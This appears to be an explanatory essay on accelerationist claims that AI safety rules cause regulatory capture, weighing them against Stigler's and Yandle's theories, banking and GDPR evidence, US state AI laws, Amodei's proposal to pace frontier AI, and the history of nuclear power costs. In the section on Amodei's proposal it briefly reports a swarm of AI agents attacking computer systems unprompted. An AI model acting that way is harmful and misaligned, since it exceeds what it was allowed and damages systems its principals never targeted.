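# Accelerationists and tech investors on regulatory capture and the history of safety regulation

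## The essays, their authors and the ideas they borrow

In the debate over AI policy, accelerationists are the investors and writers who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, under few or no AI-specific rules. Since 2023 they have campaigned against AI safety rules, meaning laws that require developers to test, report on or limit their models because of severe risks. They draw much of their case from the history of alcohol prohibition, banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis and the stalled growth of nuclear power, and conclude that safety rules will protect the largest companies from competition and make people less safe. Supporters of AI safety rules dispute both the history and its relevance to AI. Another group of critics also worries that industry will shape the rules to benefit itself, but wants stronger and more independent regulators.

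The best-known accelerationist is Marc Andreessen, who helped create the Mosaic web browser as a student at the University of Illinois and later co-founded Netscape. He is now a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which buys stakes in young technology companies. The firm backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, TIME reported, citing figures from The Information. Andreessen therefore has a financial interest in how governments treat AI, which is a reason to check his evidence but doesn't show that it is wrong.

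### Two essays from 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about dangers from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement in May on the "risk of extinction from AI". That spring OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told the Senate that his company wanted to work with government. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, Andreessen told Ben Thompson that the "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" and in Brussels too, and that he could not let it continue.

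His reply, *Why AI Will Save the World*, appeared on the a16z website on June 6, 2023, and runs to nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He then takes up five fears about AI and rejects four of them: that it will kill everyone, wreck society, end work or produce crippling inequality. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity a "category error", arguing that a machine has no evolved drive to fight, and complains that believers offer no testable hypothesis. He accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with it. He adds a danger of his own, that China will win the race for AI dominance.

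Andreessen first argues from history that every technology that matters, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic. He concedes that many new technologies did lead to bad outcomes and that a panic can contain a legitimate concern. But he objects that panic inflates the concern until nobody can reason about it, and that other people then make use of the panic.

Four months later, on October 16, Andreessen (2023) restated the argument as a creed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, written mostly in sentences that begin "We believe". He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". The manifesto also lists enemies, which are ideas and institutions, not people. They include regulatory capture, monopolies and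 cartels, so Andreessen's objection to capture is at least part of a broader position and not only a response to AI laws.

The manifesto shares its key word with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose members hold that faster technological growth is good and that no central authority should restrain it. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, with another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, as co-founder. Fortune (2023) reported that Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published that July, derives the movement's outlook from thermodynamics. Andreessen ends his manifesto with a list of "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" that includes both pseudonyms, along with Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith.

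*We're not all going to die*, a guest essay in Daily Maverick, called Andreessen's June essay "refreshing and convincing". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* was more critical, noting that early AI investors stood to gain most from the technology he was promoting and that the words "unintended consequences" appear nowhere in the manifesto. It also reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and had invited him to a forum on AI later that month.

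A sharper objection came from the critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper alarms about new inventions, for his history of panics. Jacobs asked whether anyone had ever *correctly* predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where the archive recorded those predictions. The question is fair, because nobody can work out how often alarms are false from a collection of false alarms. Andreessen's firm has not backed away from the essay, and in January 2026 it re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast conversation about it.

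### Why small groups beat large ones

Andreessen's claim that industries end up controlling their regulators has respectable academic origins. In 1971 the University of Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers, whereas economists before him had often treated bad regulation as a mistake or as a drawback accepted for the sake of some public goal.

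Only the state can lawfully use coercion on an industry's behalf. An industry could ask for cash instead, but cash attracts newcomers who want a share. Stigler's example is the quota system that limited oil imports into the United States, which cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices. By his figures, the industry would have been just as happy with half that sum in cash if refiners had not had to split it with every new refinery. So industries with political power prefer to control who may enter the market. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

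Voters put up with the quota because its $5 billion annual cost, spread over roughly 200 million Americans, came to about $25 each. To fight it, a voter would have had to learn that it existed, work out what it cost, and make it count in an election about many other issues. That isn't worth doing for $25, but a refiner with millions at stake will hire lobbyists and fund campaigns. Each company is still tempted to let its rivals pay for the lobbying, but Stigler, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argued that a compact group overcomes this problem more easily than a scattered public can (ProMarket, 2021). A politician who turns industries down therefore makes determined enemies and gains very few grateful supporters.

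Stigler's evidence supported his thesis unevenly. His best case was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long and trucks therefore threatened the railroads less. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, carry only half the load of a truck that served one. Stigler also tested whether larger and more urban professions won occupational licenses sooner, but more than half of his coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust".

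People now call all this regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. Stigler also thought that politics gives *small* firms more influence than they would have in an open market, because they have votes and sympathy. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 percent. His theory mainly predicts capture by an industry rather than by the biggest companies in it, so it fits poorly with the accelerationist version.

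Sam Peltzman, the economist who extended Stigler's work, is a better guide to rules that favor big firms. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still hurt competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives his example of the American requirement that drug companies prove new medicines safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. On that view, capture comes in degrees, and a rule may be worth having despite some capture.

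### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler explained why industries want rules, and Bruce Yandle explained how they win public acceptance for them. Yandle had joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics and was surprised that many already knew quite a bit. He was even more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he might get rid of them.

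Yandle, by then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because they sell liquor illegally and want a day without legal competition. Politicians can repeat the Baptists' moral case in public, while the bootleggers supply money and effort. Regulators also like the law because it is easy to administer.

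Andreessen sets the story of the Baptists and bootleggers in the 1920s, during national Prohibition, when the whole legal liquor trade shut down. The Independent Institute also links Yandle's illustration to Prohibition. Yandle himself kept to the example of Sunday liquor sales, including in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, a 2024 Reason article in which he applied the theory to AI.

A Sunday law moves one day's business from one group of sellers to another, but Prohibition destroyed the established brewers, distillers and saloons and enriched outlaws and newcomers. That is the opposite of large companies using regulation to keep out small ones. Yandle's 1999 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* provides a much better precedent. It describes how the Clean Air Act of 1977 forced every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive scrubbers, whether or not it burned dirty coal. Most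 environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulfur coal in the eastern states, whose competitors in the West had lost the advantage of a cleaner product. Standards of this kind are generally stricter for new plants than for existing ones, which protects companies already in business.

Yandle's theory predicts which regulations will win support and last. It doesn't show that those regulations are bad, and in the original article he wrote of the need to "improve the good regulations and prune the bad". The theory does give readers a reason to examine a rule's details. In 1999 he observed that bootleggers want a ban on Sunday *sales* but would never back a ban on Sunday *drinking*, although Baptists might. The same moral campaign can lead to a limit on a plant's emissions, which leaves the owner free to find the cheapest way of meeting it, or to a rule specifying the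 equipment, which suits whoever already owns the equipment or the patent.

Andreessen takes the theory further than Yandle did. He says that the Bootleggers win, and cites post-2008 banking reform as proof. He also counts as probable Bootleggers the researchers whose universities and think tanks pay them to study AI risk. But Yandle's bootlegger profits from the restriction itself, and a salaried researcher may earn the same whether or not any law passes. A definition loose enough to include those researchers would also include investors who profit when no law passes. Yandle is more careful about motives. When Altman proposed an agency to license AI systems, Yandle wrote that the appeal "may well be altruistic" and still called him a "potential bootlegger". The R Street Institute also says that such alliances "need not be cynical".

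### Weak and strong precaution

The accelerationists' other target is the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Andreessen says its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. Legal scholars more often trace it to West German environmental law of the early 1970s, particularly the law on air pollution.

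The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms, which differ a great deal. In the weak form, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. A government may act on incomplete evidence if the possible harm is serious, and it should weigh the cost. The Rio Declaration, adopted by governments at the 1992 United Nations environment summit, takes this form and refers to "cost-effective measures". The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so anyone who wants to do something new must first show that it is safe.

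Andreessen writes as if the precautionary principle had only a strong form. He says in the manifesto that the principle "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". This is a strong argument against demanding proof of safety, because nobody could have given such proof for fire or the microchip. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related objection: refusing a technology also carries risks, so a rule against all unproven risks would forbid the refusal too. Neither objection refutes the weak form. Among AI proposals, a duty to publish test results goes little further than the weak form, while a moratorium or a license required before release is much closer to the strong one.

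### The argument in steps

Andreessen's two essays together make five linked claims, though he never lists them. His historical examples support different claims. Banking reform bears on the second and third because it is evidence about who gains from rules. Nuclear power is evidence about what the public loses, and in that case the established companies stalled along with everyone else.

1. **Panic creates a demand for rules.** New technologies frighten people, sincere reformers amplify the fear, and politicians feel they must act. The fear may contain something real, but it arrives in a form that discourages weighing costs.
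2. **Incumbents shape the rules.** Large companies already in the market have the most at stake, the best lobbyists and the expertise that legislators lack. Andreessen expects them to end up as "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and he thinks this happens "even when the Baptists are right".
3. **Competition falls.** Licenses, tests and paperwork cost a giant little and may sink a startup or an open-source project, one that gives its software away for anyone to use and alter.
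4. **Useful technology is lost.** With fewer rivals and slower approval, some products come late and others never come. Few people protest, because hardly anyone can miss a medicine or a machine that does not exist.
5. **People are less safe.** Some of the lost technology would have saved lives, and more of them than the rules protect. This claim compares two quantities, so a count of the lives lost to delay cannot establish it without an estimate of the harm that the rules prevent.

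## Do AI safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

People who claim that incumbents shape the rules and that competition then falls are accusing particular companies. In 2023 Andreessen wrote of unnamed chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", and compared these vendors to the banks that governments consider too big to fail. In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Writing on X, he blamed the company for a rush of state bills that he thought would hurt startups.

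Sacks was still making the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The DMV is the American office that issues driving licenses, and Sacks predicted "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". A month later Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing something "very dangerous" and that he did not want an "oligopoly" controlling policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) also quotes him as saying he is proud to be an investor in Anthropic. If capture worked, it would raise the value of that investment, so his complaint is harder to attribute to self-interest than most.

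### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose a safety law costs every developer $2 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. A company with $10 million in revenue would spend 20 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent and may come out ahead if the law removes a rival. Erick Erickson argues in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) that large companies can easily absorb the fixed cost of third-party audits, which would strain a startup.

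A license required before release is a much bigger threat to small companies than a duty to publish a report, even if the two cost the same to prepare, because a small company has to keep spending while it waits for approval. A startup with $24 million in the bank that spends $2 million a month will run out of money in a year, and a six-month review would take up half of that time. Its large competitor would go on selling last year's model in the meantime.

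Much of this reverses if a rule applies only above a size threshold, set by revenue, spending or training computation. If the law starts at $500 million in revenue, the $10 million company pays nothing, and the smallest company covered pays 0.4 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an August 2026 post on X, writing that his company tries to make proposals that slow the leading developers while "*advantaging* smaller competitors". His examples were revenue thresholds and government tests that are stricter for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, than for weaker ones.

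Accelerationists reply that legislators can lower a threshold once the law and its agency exist, and that rules for the biggest developers can affect startups indirectly, because many startups build on models that a larger company gives away. If that company stopped releasing its models because it could not control how others used them, the startups would lose a free input. Erickson thinks Meta's open models are the most exposed. Amodei says he wants to "leave room for open-weights models", whose trained parameters anyone can download, but he also supports testing them as they approach the frontier. The second argument therefore has some force even against a law that exempts every startup.

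Kahn accepts that big restaurant chains probably find regulation easier than family businesses do, but points out that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that diners are better off with food safety rules. The comparison is imperfect because somebody with a modest loan can open a restaurant, whereas training a frontier model may cost $100 million or more. Compliance costs are small next to that, since $2 million is at most 2 percent of such a training run. The price of computing already keeps most startups away from the frontier, and would do so even without any AI law.

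### The big banks and the Dodd-Frank Act

Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking reform that Congress passed in July 2010, as proof that bootleggers win. He writes that reformers wanted to break up the giant banks, but the banks co-opted the law and the same banks "are much, much larger now". They did grow in dollar terms. The four largest, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo, had combined assets of about $7.6 trillion at the end of 2010 and about $11 trillion at the end of 2022, a few months before he wrote.

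That is growth of about 45 percent, while the American economy grew by about 70 percent in dollar terms. The four banks' share of the industry's assets had jumped earlier, through mergers during the financial crisis. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America bought Countrywide and agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, more than doubling its own assets within a year. Federal officials encouraged or helped arrange several of these deals to stop failing firms from bringing down others. The four banks' share then stayed roughly level under Dodd-Frank, so the crisis explains their position much better than the reform does.

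Small banks are better evidence for Andreessen's argument. Investors founded more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none afterwards. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich fitted a model of bank entry to data from 1976 to 2013. They found that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least 75 percent of the fall without any change in regulation. New rules could therefore explain up to a quarter of it, which would still be a significant loss of competition.

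Andreessen is also right that the reformers lost. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have capped the size of the largest banks. But in that case the sign of the industry's influence is a restriction that Congress left out of the law, so someone who sees evidence of capture there could as easily conclude that the law should have been tougher.

### European websites and apps

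The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives the accelerationists stronger evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside companies that supplied them with advertising, traffic measurement and similar services. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer of these suppliers for visitors in the EU. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the business that regulators watched most closely.

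The losses among phone apps were heavier. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Using a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' long-run benefit from apps fell by about a third, not counting any gains in privacy.

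These findings matter because they suggest that a law can help Google even when lawmakers did not intend it to. But GDPR applies to lone app developers as well as Google, with only minor relief for small firms. Both studies are therefore good evidence of what an AI law without a size threshold might do, but weaker evidence about one with a $500 million threshold.

### Whom the state AI laws cover

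California and New York have written AI safety rules that apply only above certain thresholds. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December.

| Law | Main duties | Who is covered | Companies and investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety plans, outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z against; Elon Musk in favor; Anthropic lukewarm |
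| SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic in favor; a16z critical |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Bill as passed: $100 million in computing costs. Version agreed with Hochul: $500 million in revenue | a16z against; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version |

Three of the largest AI companies lobbied against SB 1047, which they would hardly have done if it protected them. The charge of regulatory capture fits Anthropic better because it supported SB 53, though Amodei says he was "ambivalent" about SB 1047 and objected to its lower threshold. He overstates when he writes that SB 53 completely exempts companies under $500 million, because a smaller developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations must still publish a report on it and tell the state about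 serious incidents. The error matters little in practice because few small companies can afford such a model.

The prediction that thresholds will fall has also not held so far. New York replaced a threshold of $100 million in computing costs with one of $500 million in revenue, and California's law puts its heaviest duties on a narrower group than the state's earlier bill would have. In 2018, Congress likewise raised from $50 billion to $250 billion the assets at which a bank automatically comes under Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision.

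Pressure to regulate smaller developers could still build. California counts a model as a frontier model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train. If developers learn to get more out of the same computation, models below that threshold could match those above it, and the law would exclude some of the powerful systems it was meant to cover, including some built by incumbents. The obvious fix would be to lower the threshold, as accelerationists fear, but that would bring in smaller developers unless legislators also kept a revenue test. With a revenue test, however, a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train a dangerous model and escape the heaviest duties. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047 in 2024, saying it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

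### Amodei's request to slow down

In September 2026, a proposal for AI companies to coordinate gave the word "cartel" a more literal meaning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that safety work needed time to keep up. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Amodei called on governments to require other companies to do the same.

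An agreement between competitors about how fast to improve their products can be challenged under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. According to Alina Maria Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), he asked for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. They based their complaint almost entirely on the executives' public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

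Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. Jody Godoy (2026) noted in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Some senators were more receptive and had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill, Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By October AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid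 'Moat-Digging'*.

Whether pacing would help the leaders depends on who has to slow down. They would lose ground if only the best models were restrained, but if the whole field slowed down, they would keep their positions and save money on research. In August Amodei wrote that restraining only the top models "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but in the September essay he promised developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant their advantage over one another, or over China. An antitrust official would want that clarified in writing before granting anything.

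*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. If Congress set those limits, the companies would have much less need for a private agreement, and the charge that they were forming a cartel would be much weaker. Lobbyists would still fight over where to set the limits.

### Sincere warnings and convenient rules

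In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that companies did not invent the danger, and he considers this one of the few easy questions in the AI debate. His first evidence is that people with no company to protect are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. He adds that several researchers gave up large sums to speak out, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company.

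His second point is that Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to make them cooperate. He proposed something similar in September 2026, so he didn't invent the idea to protect Anthropic's lead. Alexander also argues that if the warnings were a corporate plot, it would be an "incredibly dumb" one.

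This answers the charge of "fear-mongering", at least where it means bad faith, but not the charge of regulatory capture. Yandle's Baptists are sincere by definition, and Andreessen allows that they may be right. A sincere executive will tend to think his own company's safety practices are the correct ones. A law that makes those practices compulsory then costs his company the least, much as the 1977 scrubber rule suited owners of high-sulfur coal. This can happen without anyone lying, so checking for it requires reading the bill.

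Erickson makes a different accusation, that part-owners of Anthropic also fund the movement to regulate it. He names Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both early investors in the company and major donors to AI safety groups. The overlap is real and worth disclosing. But both men were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic was founded in 2021, so Alexander's argument from timing applies to them too.

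### The accusers' own interests

Andreessen asked readers to look at who profits, and the same question applies to a16z. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) present the firm as the champion of startups against incumbents, who they say keep out newcomers with "a wall of laws and regulations". They promise to back or oppose politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party. Mike Masnick, editor of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the claim "always rang hollow", because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest incumbents. The firm has also invested in OpenAI and Musk's xAI, as well as in smaller challengers such as the French developer Mistral, so it stands to gain from light regulation whichever of them wins.

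a16z mostly asks for no restriction at all, so it isn't a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but it has put a good deal of money behind its position. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, which supports candidates who prefer a single light national framework to differing state laws. Lonsdale and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also back the fund. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic responded in February 2026 by giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safety rules.

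This spending fits Stigler's theory, since small groups with a lot at stake are spending heavily while most voters have never heard of either fund. But the sides don't divide as Andreessen's account requires. The president of one leading AI company is paying to defeat AI safety rules while another leading company is paying to promote them, which would be unusual if the leading companies were acting as a cartel.

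### Capture as a reason for enforcement

Some of Amodei's sharpest critics want more regulation. Timothy Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

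Dave Karpf, a political scientist who studies technology, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei means what he says, but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic because the company wants government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. His main worry is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

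Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei had called in June for mandatory testing of advanced models. But Karpf's point about enforcement doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. His example of monitoring backed by strong enforcement is banking after 2008, which Andreessen sees as the classic case of capture.

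New York has moved somewhat toward Karpf's position. The RAISE Act sets up an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. But the act's fines are small relative to a large AI company's revenue, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In August 2026 Kahn cited a report that Anthropic was taking in revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, or about $3 million every 24 minutes.

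## Did regulation stop nuclear power, and did that cost lives?

Andreessen bases his claim that safety rules cause deaths mainly on nuclear power. In the manifesto he writes that Richard Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and was right to. He blames the shortfall on the precautionary principle, which he thinks was devised to keep reactors from spreading, and calls this "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He is wrong about Nixon's plan and mostly wrong about the principle, but building too few reactors could still have caused many deaths in the West.

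### Nixon's plan and a German principle

Nixon announced Project Independence on television during the Arab oil embargo. His speech, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, set a goal for the United States to meet its energy needs from its own sources by 1980. Most of the measures concerned coal, oil, gas and lower thermostats, and the speech set no target for nuclear plants. But Nixon already thought it took too long to bring a nuclear plant into service, and he asked the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to help cut the time from ten years to six.

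The number 1,000 probably comes from the AEC's forecasts. In 1972 the agency forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of US nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, a 1994 article for the Energy Information Administration. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. By 1994 the country had 99 gigawatts. But a thousand large reactors running 90 percent of the time would make about 7,900 terawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what all American power plants generated in 2000, so most of the reactors that were never built would have had no customers for their electricity.

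In West Germany, the precautionary principle came from a 1971 environmental program and a 1974 law on air pollution and noise. The best support for Andreessen is an older statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1959, which allowed a reactor license only if the operator had taken the precautions that current science and technology required. But the act's first stated purpose was to promote nuclear energy. In 1978 West Germany's constitutional court upheld the act's licensing clause in a case about a new type of reactor, and ruled that citizens must accept the small risk that remains after reasonable precautions.

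The dates don't fit either, because governments began writing the principle into international agreements in the 1980s, after American utilities had placed their last reactor order of the century in 1978. If precaution held back American reactors, it did so through radiation rules that did not come from the German principle.

### Radiation rules and two building projects

Two days after the manifesto, a16z published a more careful account of what went wrong, *How to Scale Nuclear Power* (McEntush, 2023). McEntush criticizes the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size. By a standard estimate, 1,000 millisieverts raises a person's chance of dying of cancer by about five percentage points. Under the model, one millisievert therefore carries a risk of about one in 20,000, which means about 50 deaths if a million people receive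 that dose. An American gets about three millisieverts a year from natural sources.

Regulators combine this model with a rule that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA, even when doses are already below the legal limit. McEntush objects that nobody has clearly defined "reasonably". The engineer Jack Devanney goes further in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020). He argues that if a cheaper design leaves money to spare, a regulator can find it reasonable to demand more protection, which uses up the savings and keeps nuclear power from ever getting cheaper than its rivals.

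The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, does define "reasonable" in dollars in its cost-benefit guidance. Since 2022 it has valued avoiding ten millisieverts, added up over everyone exposed, at about $5,200. It gets that figure by multiplying a $9 million value for a human life by the estimated risk of harm. In principle this stops the ratchet, though it may not help a company arguing with a cautious reviewer much. The evidence against the linear model is also weaker than McEntush implies. A 2023 BMJ study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, with no sign of a smaller effect per unit at low doses.

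McEntush's next complaint is easier to accept. Regulators changed their requirements during construction, so builders had to redesign, and sometimes redo, what they had started. A later example is the requirement, introduced after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that new reactors withstand the impact of an airliner.

But he blames regulators only in part. He writes that success in nuclear power depends "much more" on project management, financing and policy than on advanced engineering or safety. The Washington Public Power Supply System started building five reactors in the 1970s, with different suppliers, crews and designs, and finished only one. Palo Verde in Arizona, where regulators, designers and builders cooperated closely, took 12 years and cost about $3,000 per kilowatt in today's money, compared with more than $10,000 for new American plants. The same federal agency oversaw both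 projects through the same years, including the aftermath of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, so its rules alone cannot explain why only Palo Verde succeeded.

### Why American reactors became so expensive

Comparing countries is one way to tell whether reactors are bound to become expensive. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. It uses "overnight" cost, which excludes interest. According to a summary of the data by AEI, a conservative think tank, American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after Three Mile Island. Costs rose much less in other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Nordhaus concludes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that costs depend more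 on a country's policies and institutions than on the technology.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) harshly criticized the original paper. They pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs seemed to fall in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national nuclear utility, without an independent audit. They also complained that the data were secret, but the data can now be downloaded from the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

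Their objection to leaving out interest is more serious. Suppose a company borrows $5 billion in even installments at 10 percent to build a reactor. If construction takes six years, the company will owe about $6.7 billion on opening day, but if it takes 12 years, the debt will be about $9.3 billion. High interest rates in the late 1970s and early 1980s made every delay more expensive, whether an inspector or an incompetent contractor had caused it. The critics' point strengthens part of the accelerationist case, because overnight costs leave out the interest that slow licensing adds.

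Licensing became much slower, and the slowdown began before the Three Mile Island accident. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) found that the AEC's reviews averaged 14 months for construction permits issued before a 1971 court decision. The decision required the agency to write its own environmental impact statements, and reviews already under way ended up averaging 40 months. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, overnight costs also rose by 190 percent across the 48 reactors whose construction began in or after 1967 and finished before the accident. This timing is evidence against blaming the accident, but regulation could still be responsible.

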